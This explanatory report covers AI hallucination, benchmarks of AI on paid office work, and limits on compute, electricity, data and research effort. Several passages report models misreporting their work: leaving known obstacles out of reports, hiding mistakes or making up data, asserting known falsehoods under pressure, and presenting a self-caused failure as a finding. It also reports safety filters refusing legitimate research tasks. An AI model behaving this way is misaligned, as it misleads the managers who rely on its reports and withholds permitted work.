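Hallucination rates have fallen sharply over the long run, but they have risen in some individual releases. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. The same system card describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. That isn't hallucination in the sense of Kalai and colleagues' theory, since the model knows the truth, but the reader still gets a false statement. In contrast, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

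OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models drew similar complaints in November. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese press report, says that developers who tried them found unstable results and more hallucination, although GPT-6.2 Astra came second on Artificial Analysis's general index. First-week impressions are weak evidence, but OpenAI's own tests found a related problem. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

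For an employer, this may be worse than a wrong date. A manager who delegates a long task to an agent often reads only its report, and if the report leaves out a failed step, the manager has no reason to check. OpenAI also disclosed six incidents in September in which its models hid mistakes or made up data, according to Constantin (2026) in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. These cases show that the behavior happens outside tests designed to provoke it, but not how common it is.

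### Errors that reached the courts

The best-known hallucinations in professional work are invented court cases. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six fake decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. By the end of 2025 a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide involving AI-invented material.

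This count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right. It does show that people skip even easy checks, since looking up a citation in a legal database takes a minute or two. Giving AI tools access to real case law reduced hallucinations but didn't eliminate them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) found that specialist research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. Those tools are now two years out of date, and the models behind such products have improved a great deal since.

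### What an error rate does to a job

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. An AI can do it instead, but the person spends 10 minutes checking the result and does the task by hand if it is wrong. With an error rate of *e*, the person spends an average of 10 + 60*e* minutes per task, so the AI saves 50 − 60*e* minutes.

This assumes that the check finds every error. If it misses one error in ten, the person redoes only nine in ten faulty tasks, but the firm has to deal with the rest later. The last two columns of the table show the net saving if each missed error takes 10 or 100 hours to fix. The 10-hour case might be a wrong figure in a report that a client has already used, and the 100-hour case a false citation that leads to a court hearing.

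| Error rate | Human time per task | Saved if the check finds every error | Saved if missed errors cost 10 hours | Saved if missed errors cost 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 min | 47 min | 44 min | 17 min |
| 20% | 22 min | 38 min | 27 min | −81 min |
| 50% | 40 min | 20 min | −7 min | −277 min |

An AI that is wrong on half its tasks still saves a third of the work if its errors are easy to spot. But if missed errors each take 100 hours to fix, the AI loses the firm money once it is wrong on more than about 8% of tasks. The cost of missed errors therefore matters much more than the error rate that benchmarks report. The error rate also has to be measured per task, because a memo with 20 factual claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, has an 18% chance of containing at least one falsehood.

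The example is unfair to the AI because it assumes the person is infallible. If the AI makes errors on 5% of tasks and one error in ten is missed, faulty work gets through on 0.5% of tasks. Many people working alone have a higher error rate.

Human time also determines how many jobs are left. If demand for the work stays the same and missed errors are ignored, employment on this task falls by 33% at an error rate of 50%, by 63% at 20%, and by 78% at 5%. Even at zero errors it falls by only 83%, because the 10-minute check remains. Once the error rate is below about 5%, further accuracy therefore removes few jobs until the firm trusts the AI enough to stop checking. Skipping the check saves time overall once fewer than about 2% of tasks are wrong if each missed error takes up 10 hours, or fewer than about one in 500 if each takes up 100 hours.

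A model that declined the tasks it would otherwise get wrong could change these results even if it couldn't do any more tasks correctly. If the AI with a 20% error rate said "I don't know" on exactly those tasks, the person would do them by hand and check the rest, spending an average of 20 minutes per task across both groups. That would save 40 minutes per task however serious an error would have been, compared with a loss of 81 minutes in the worst case above. No current model declines so precisely, but Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate suggests that developers can get much closer than most have.

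The error rate a job can tolerate depends mainly on how quickly someone can spot a mistake and how much damage it does. An advertising writer who asks for ten slogans can discard half of them at a glance, so an error rate of 50% is tolerable. Programmers can accept many failed attempts when automatic tests catch the failures. In bookkeeping and routine insurance claims, most mistakes are reversible, so a rate of 5% or even 20% may be acceptable if a person reviews the work. Court filings, audit opinions and tax advice need a rate of a few percent at most with careful review, and about one in 500 or lower without it.

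The reviewer also has to be able to recognize a mistake, which in law or accounting usually means a senior person. A firm whose AI drafts contracts with a 5% error rate still needs the partner who checks them, but it may need fewer of the junior lawyers who used to write first drafts.

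## Tests of AI on paid office work

Hallucination rates measure single answers rather than the finished work clients pay for, so several research groups have given AI agents projects that professionals had been paid to do, or tasks closely modeled on real jobs. The best scores range from 19% to 83%. The researchers' choice of tasks and pass mark explains more of this range than differences between the models do.

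### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that human professionals had already completed. They bought most of the projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, product design and data analysis. Each comes with a written brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

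An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether it passes. To pass, the work must satisfy the brief as well as the professional's does, and a reasonable client would have to accept it. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects it passes.

The judges agreed with each other 94% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems because almost every project failed. Judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. However, the researchers audited every piece of AI work that the judges had passed. The standard is also hard for a person to meet. Freelancers choosing which old projects to sell probably picked good ones, so a second freelancer working from the same brief would not score 100% either.

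In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5% (six projects), and GPT-5's was 1.7%. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the AI work, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One typical failure was an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertising images, report writing and interactive charts. They were also small jobs. Manus's six were worth $1,720 in total, an average of under $300, while the average across all projects was $633.

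The scores rose sharply in July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 16% for Claude Fable 5. (The Center, a nonprofit, runs the index with the data company Scale AI.) The models had improved, but each agent also now had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized its work like a demanding client and sent it back for revision. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. There is no score for an older model under the new conditions, so it is not known how much of the rise came from better models.

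The compute budget also affects whether AI would replace freelancers. Suppose a client tried Fable 5 on every project before hiring a freelancer. If the projects it passed were of average value, the client would save an average of about $100 per project (16% of $633) but could spend up to $150 on compute for each one. Many attempts would cost less than the limit, and a client who knew which kinds of project suit AI would do much better. Still, at those prices, an automation rate of 16% didn't mean that AI was ready to take over 16% of the work.

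The first figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report. That figure corresponds to 35 passes. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still far ahead of the other models. The Center now gives 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 passes out of 240, so Fable 5 probably passed three of the last 22.

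Claude Opus 5.5 now has the highest score on the leaderboard from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, at 21.25%, or 51 of 240 projects. Because the sample is small, each of these recent rates has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the lead over Fable 5 is uncertain, but the rise from 2.5% is clear.

Evaluating all this work by hand is slow, so the Center also tried an AI judge. The researchers adjusted it until it passed roughly 3% of the older models' work, about the same share as human evaluators did. When it then judged newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators passed, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human share. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an AI judge can pass work that people would reject. The brief asked for a bathroom redesign with photorealistic renders. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive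 picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, and current agents are bad at operating such software.

The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress. But a test scored only by AI judges could show a large rise in usable work when much of the rise is in work that only looks usable. Employers who want AI to check AI's work have the same problem.

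The Decoder's headline *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* overstates the July result. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. It also contains a lot of design, audio and video work, which few accountants or administrators do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, part of a collection of benchmark reviews, gives the verdict "Not enough info". The researchers keep 230 of the projects secret, which stops developers from training on them but also makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

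On these projects, AI's success rate did not fall as the time a person needed rose. A skilled person can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but models still fail at it, while some digital art takes a person hours and a model minutes. This strengthens METR's warning against reading the time horizons described earlier as the length of office work AI can do.

### Well-specified tasks

AI looks far better on OpenAI's GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants, nurses and financial analysts, in the industries that contribute most to US economic output. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a person's version with the AI's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

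When GDPval came out in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, which means the professionals preferred the human version to GPT-5.4's in only about one comparison in six. OpenAI has since released several successors to GPT-5.4. The first, GPT-5.5, passed only 6.3% of the freelance projects.

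Part of the explanation is the kind of task. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, which are what language models do best. The tasks are also self-contained. A task might ask for a report on why a department overspent, for example, and supply the right spreadsheet. In a finance office, somebody has to notice the overspending, find out which of three versions of the spreadsheet is current, and learn that the sales director disputes one of the figures. A professional who has written a clear brief and attached the right files has already done a good part of the job.

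One-off tasks also leave out later complications, such as a client changing their mind or an early mistake spoiling later work. A reader may prefer the better-organized of two reports even though neither is fit to send. Win rates also count a slightly weaker report and a disastrous one equally, as one loss each.

### An employer's own standard

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, by the standards it applies to its staff. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the first test, in which researcher Anson Ho gave the best available agents tasks from his job. The agents failed every task. Epoch has since expanded the experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

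Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Epoch would be happy to hand over a task only at 100%. It would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it, so by that standard the models completed none of the tasks.

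The missing 35% often includes the most important part. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token budget (the amount of text each could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code ran and the report included a result, so the work could have satisfied much of a checklist, but a manager who didn't examine the setup might have published the mistaken finding.

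Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment or the ability to spot patterns. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many examples of Epoch's graphics, while a staff designer produced a simple one.

Epoch had removed one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, which is the clearest case in any of these tests of AI taking over a task. Because the test drops a task once models can do it, a count of passes on the remaining tasks understates what AI can do at Epoch.

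In November, all six models that Hong tested, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still fell short of the employee standard. The test covered only eleven tasks at one small research organization, and a payroll office would have different tasks. But Epoch would have used the work, so its standard is probably closer to an employer's than GDPval's is.

### Fields where AI is worth the most

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, thinks a test of frontier models shouldn't try to represent the whole economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that many tasks already don't justify the price of the best model. GDPx, which SemiAnalysis launched on November 1, has 206 tasks from 11 fields where better models would be most valuable, including law, finance, software engineering, chip design, biology, cybersecurity and AI research.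 Fourteen specialized companies helped to write the tasks.

Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12%. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%, while the best Google model was at 10.9%. A rise from 12% to 19% in under four weeks is hard to reconcile with a plateau, though it comes from only two releases.

Two scoring rules lower the models' results. Some models have safety filters that block certain requests in biology, cybersecurity and alignment research, and a blocked task counts as a failure. Law and finance tasks are also pass or fail by default, with no credit for a nearly correct answer. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that drops the three filtered fields and gives partial credit. The second ranking is a fairer measure of ability. An employer would care more about the first, because a refused task still needs a person, and a contract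 with one bad clause may be worth no more than one with five.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested models on job tasks from more than 50 industries, and the models scored below 25%, as The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July. Another test, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour workdays in which an agent's duties change and it must follow the organization's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), but 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. The top two results are evidence against the idea that models can only do isolated tasks, although a simulated office contains only the complications its designers thought of.

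### Why the scores differ so widely

| Test | Work | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | Comparisons that the AI wins or ties | 83% (March 2026) |
| ORGWorld | Simulated nine-hour workdays | Days completed | 69.6% |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from Epoch's own work | Rubric items met | 65% (October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Projects as good as the professional's | 21.25% |
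| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 high-value fields | Task scores, pass or fail in law and finance | 19.3% |

The pass mark alone can change a score greatly. Epoch's October result is 65% by rubric items met and zero by tasks that Epoch would have accepted. The Remote Labor Index also counts acceptable tasks, so its 21% is in one sense a better result than Epoch's 65%.

Task selection matters about as much. GDPval consists largely of documents and spreadsheets, while many of the freelance projects require an agent to watch a video, listen to a recording or rotate a 3D model to check it. GDPx tasks are chosen for their difficulty. None of these tests covers all office work. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that GDPval covers 47.8% of work activities, more than any other benchmark in the comparison, and that all the benchmarks together cover 56.5%. High scores on all of them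 would be no evidence of how well AI does the remaining 43.5%.

Missing context explains only part of the gap. The freelance briefs are about as complete as GDPval's, because the researchers made sure each contained everything the work required, and models still fail most of them. Missing context matters more in Epoch's test, where a model has to gather much of the context itself. Budgets also affect scores, since a tight limit can cause a capable agent to fail and a generous one can allow passes that cost more than any client would pay.

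Ordinary benchmarks are even further from usable work. *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, a discussion on LessWrong, suggests this is partly because researchers around 2016 did not expect language models to do economically useful tasks, so they built simple, cheap substitutes for real work. Hong and colleagues add that benchmark designers tend to base difficulty on what earlier models could do and choose tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for the test. A model can therefore gain 20 points on a benchmark while its output at work goes from needing heavy correction to needing moderate correction, which the employer still has to pay somebody to do.

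### Why jobs might go late and then quickly

If the items on a rubric are independent, the chance of meeting all of them is the product of the chances of meeting each one, as with the steps of a long task. A model that meets each of 20 requirements 65% of the time will almost never meet them all, but at 90% it does so on 12% of its attempts, and at 99% on 82%. A firm that needs every requirement met therefore can't hand over any work during most of the rise in the average score, and can hand over most of it only as the score gains its last few points.

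In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, judges compared the agents' work with each other's. Newer models generally did better, but nearly all of the improvement was in work that a client still wouldn't accept, and no model passed more than 2.5% of projects.

In a simple model, the quality of an AI's work varies from task to task along a bell curve, and clients accept anything above a fixed bar. The bar starts two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the AI's average, so the AI passes about 2% of tasks. Its average then rises by one standard deviation at a time. Each job consists of ten tasks, and the AI's chance of passing one doesn't depend on whether it passes the others.

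| Improvement | Tasks AI can do | Jobs with all ten tasks done | Jobs with at most one task left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 step | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 steps | 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 3 steps | 84% | 18% | 51% |
| 4 steps | 98% | 79% | 98% |

The first two rows are close to what happened between October 2025 and July 2026, when the best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. Opus 5.5's rate of 21% would be about a fifth of the way through the next step. Almost every job comes within reach in the last two steps and almost none in the first two, even though the steps are all the same size.

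Real jobs would probably be automated more gradually than this. The tasks within a job resemble one another, so a data-entry clerk's might all become automatable early and a negotiator's all late. Some freelance projects may also be so hard for AI that they don't belong on the same curve as the rest. A large firm can also cut jobs before AI can do a whole one. If AI does half the tasks of ten clerks, the firm can give the remaining tasks to five of them, provided that the tasks can be separated and the amount of work doesn't grow. The sudden version fits a small company's only bookkeeper better, since the company can't cut half the position if someone has to be there every day.

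In the model, the effect of a plateau on office work depends heavily on when it comes. If progress stopped after the second step, AI could do half of all tasks but almost no complete jobs, and most office workers would have a powerful assistant they still had to supervise. If it stopped two equal steps later, almost all jobs in the model would need a person for at most one task in ten.

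## Whether chips, electricity, data and research effort can keep growing

How far a plateau would protect office jobs depends on when it came, which a shortage of chips, electricity, data or research effort could determine. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that bottlenecks in data or energy will slow or flatten progress before 2030, but also that progress will continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research. As of the end of 2026, no input has run out, but several are growing at rates that probably can't last much beyond 2028, so it matters a great deal whether research done by AI can make up the difference.

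### Training compute and the cost of a run

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown about 3.5-fold a year. The largest run in Epoch AI's public summary is Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication.)

The record cost of a training run in Epoch AI's database has risen more slowly than that average suggests. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that it rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would have raised it about 65-fold. Secrecy probably explains much of the gap, because developers have mostly stopped publishing the details outsiders need to estimate a run's size.

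Outsiders can still check whether the hardware for a larger run exists. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run in December 2026 would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its timeline put Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data center in Tennessee, at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves about 40% of that. At that rate, Colossus 2 could finish a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in about 130 days.

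The same calculation leaves less room for growth in January 2028. A training run that kept to the trend would then need 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest planned site on Epoch AI's list, Meta's Hyperion, would have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s and would take about 220 days to complete the run. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because chips and methods improve so fast that a developer who starts later can overtake one who is still training. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, which would bring them to nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If they then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

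Developers can get around this by spreading a run over several sites or using less precise arithmetic, which is faster. The list of planned sites is also bound to be incomplete for 2028, since builders now turn empty land into a working data center in under two years.

### A forecast from 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) is the best forecast to check because it quantified four possible limits, while many commentators only asserted that a limit must exist. The four are power, chips, data and the "latency wall", which comes from unavoidable delays inside a training run. The table lists the paper's central estimates, with a simple projection from Grok 4 in the last two columns.

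| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 | Compared with GPT-4 | Date reached at 5× a year | Date reached at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 10,000 times | early 2029 | late 2029 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 FLOP | 50,000 times | early 2030 | late 2030 |
| Data | 2 × 10^30 FLOP | 80,000 times | mid-2030 | mid-2031 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^31 FLOP | 1,000,000 times | mid-2032 | mid-2033 |

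*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, with electricity supply the first limit on further growth and chip manufacturing capacity the second. Each estimate had a range of more than tenfold, so the order of the limits is more useful than the dates.

Epoch AI's forecast has held up well so far. It assumed that training compute would grow fourfold a year. At that rate, GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 would grow to 5 × 10^26 by July 2025, which matches Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The forecast also projected campuses of one to five gigawatts by 2030, and the first gigawatt campus arrived in 2026. It listed high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, as one of the two tightest points in chip production, and the worst shortage is now in that memory.

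Nobody has tested the latency limit yet. Each training step changes the model's parameters, so it has to finish before the next one starts. Signals take a minimum time to travel between chips, which limits how many steps fit into nine months. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a separate Epoch AI paper finds that runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP already become inefficient on current hardware, because chips spend more time moving data than calculating. At fivefold growth, training runs would reach that size in late 2027, well before the power limit. Efficiency declines gradually, though, and developers can delay the decline by processing more data in each step.

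### Chips and memory

Total chip supply is growing much more slowly than frontier training runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips, by contrast, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter.

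Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their share was 25%, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, they would have 40% in 2026 and 64% in 2027, and would need slightly more than the whole supply in 2028. Google, Meta and cloud customers want chips too, so the shortage would start earlier. Epoch AI also expects developers to reach this limit within a few years. After that, a developer's growth would depend on total chip production, and AI capital expenditure is already close to $1 trillion a year.

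*Slowdown After 2028* makes the pessimistic version of this argument. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that about six years' worth of scaling would take 20 to 25 years. Figures from Genewein and colleagues imply a similar slowdown. They attribute recent growth to hardware that provides 1.5 times more compute per dollar each year and spending that grows 2.5-fold a year. If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year, and it would take about 3.3 years to match one year of current growth.

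Even if spending stopped growing, progress would slow less than this suggests. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Together, the three factors multiply effective compute about 11-fold a year. Without growth in spending it would grow 4.5-fold, so a year's progress at the current rate would take about 1.6 years. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate with fewer chips to test them on.

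Memory is currently the scarcest component. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, according to estimates by the market researcher IDC reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs each to fall about 14%. It expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

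So far, the memory shortage has hurt people who buy cheap phones more than AI developers, who can outbid them. But AI companies already use half the capacity, so their share can double only once. If AI's need for memory grew as fast as its computing power and memory production stayed flat, they would use up the other half in about nine months. New factories and chips that need less memory per calculation will lengthen that period, but memory still looks like the nearest limit on the number of chips.

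A compute shortage would affect customers as well as training. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Since then, software and chip design have helped a good deal. Over a year, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. For office work, the effect on customers may matter more than the effect on training, because an employer can't replace a department with agents if the developer has no spare compute or charges so much that people are cheaper.

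### Electricity and the votes against data centers

The record for electrical power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In the spring of 2026, the site with the most computing power was Anthropic and Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, which had about 1.1 gigawatts of electrical power and cost about $35 billion. Worldwide, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to what New York State uses.

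Growth has exceeded even the alarming projections. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated from earlier growth that the leading machine in June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and nine gigawatts, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported. The paper had power needs doubling every year, which implies about 0.56 gigawatts in June 2026. New Carlisle had twice that. If the ten-month doubling continued, a single site would reach nine gigawatts in late 2028, as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce.

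Getting connected to the grid is harder than generating the power. In many parts of the US, a large new customer has to wait years for a connection while the utility studies the request and builds lines and substations. Several developers have stopped waiting and installed their own gas turbines, as xAI did for Colossus 1 in Memphis. They can afford this because a new gas plant in the US costs very roughly $2.5 billion per gigawatt, or about 8% of what New Carlisle cost, so a developer could pay double for power and hardly change the total. However, turbine makers' order books now stretch for years, and developers can't shorten that wait so easily by paying more.

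Political opposition is a newer obstacle. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). CNBC counted 41 such measures restricting construction in 10 states, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026).

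These votes will not affect the models of 2027, which developers will train at sites already running or nearly finished. Construction takes up to two years, so any lost projects would mostly reduce capacity in 2028, when limits on chip supply and the length of training runs may also be tightening. Developers can move to a friendlier county, state or country. But 40 defeats in 41 votes suggest that friendly counties will become harder to find, and a state or federal law would be much harder to avoid than a town ordinance.

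### Text, synthetic data and practice tasks

Epoch AI's usual estimate, quoted by Longterm Wiki, is that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text and that developers will run out of it between 2026 and 2032. The token count allows for quality and for training on the same text several times.

That window is wide largely because developers can choose how much data to use per parameter. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla made standard, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Training runs would reach that size around the beginning of 2028 if compute keeps growing fivefold a year. But many developers train smaller models on far more data. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same text supports only 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, which the trend reaches at about the end of 2026. Reinforcement learning postpones both dates somewhat, since it uses compute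 without using up text. Epoch AI's 2024 study found a much higher data limit because it also counted images, video and audio.

So some developers may well be running short of new public text now, but their models have kept improving. One substitute is synthetic data, which models generate. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lose whatever is rare in the original data. Developers avoid the worst of this loss by keeping human text in the mix and discarding synthetic material that fails a check. Such checks are again easier in mathematics and programming than in most office work.

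Practice tasks for reinforcement learning are the other substitute, and they bear directly on white-collar jobs. The LessWrong post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how companies make them. The company picks a narrow piece of work, such as a cross-border leveraged buyout, and hires someone who does it for a living. The expert builds a simulated office for an agent, with a data room, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Frontier developers buy thousands of these environments for their models to practice in. The post puts the industry at $10 billion.

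Experts' time limits the supply of this kind of data. If an environment cost $10,000, $10 billion would pay for a million of them, or more than a thousand for each of the 921 occupations in OpenAI's jobs study. Real spending is much less evenly spread, because developers concentrate on programming and a few well-paid fields. Still, the supply isn't fixed, and agents increasingly help to interview the experts and build the environments. A good success criterion is harder to buy for work whose quality becomes clear only months later. A shortage of data would therefore hold back judgment-heavy office work first, while models kept improving at work that software can check.

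### Research effort, now partly supplied by AI

Better algorithms come from researchers, and until recently research effort grew only as fast as companies could hire. The best evidence that this has changed is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks with the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

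The main measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found scores rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

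Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

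Readers of METR's report can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted parts of it. Anthropic described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The company is also about to list its shares, so it benefits if investors believe its progress is speeding up. But METR's staff saw the unredacted material and did not expect this result. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

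The finding also has consequences under Anthropic's rules, which set a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the main threshold.

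In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers. If agents did 46% of a researcher's work instantly and the other 54% took as long as before, the researcher would finish 1.85 times as fast.

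OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, which is comparable to a good researcher's pay. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had been doubling roughly every month. That can't continue for long, since another year at that rate would bring it to nearly $10 million a day for each researcher. As AI supplies more of the research effort, that effort increasingly depends on the same chips as the other inputs to AI progress.

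Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, senior executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

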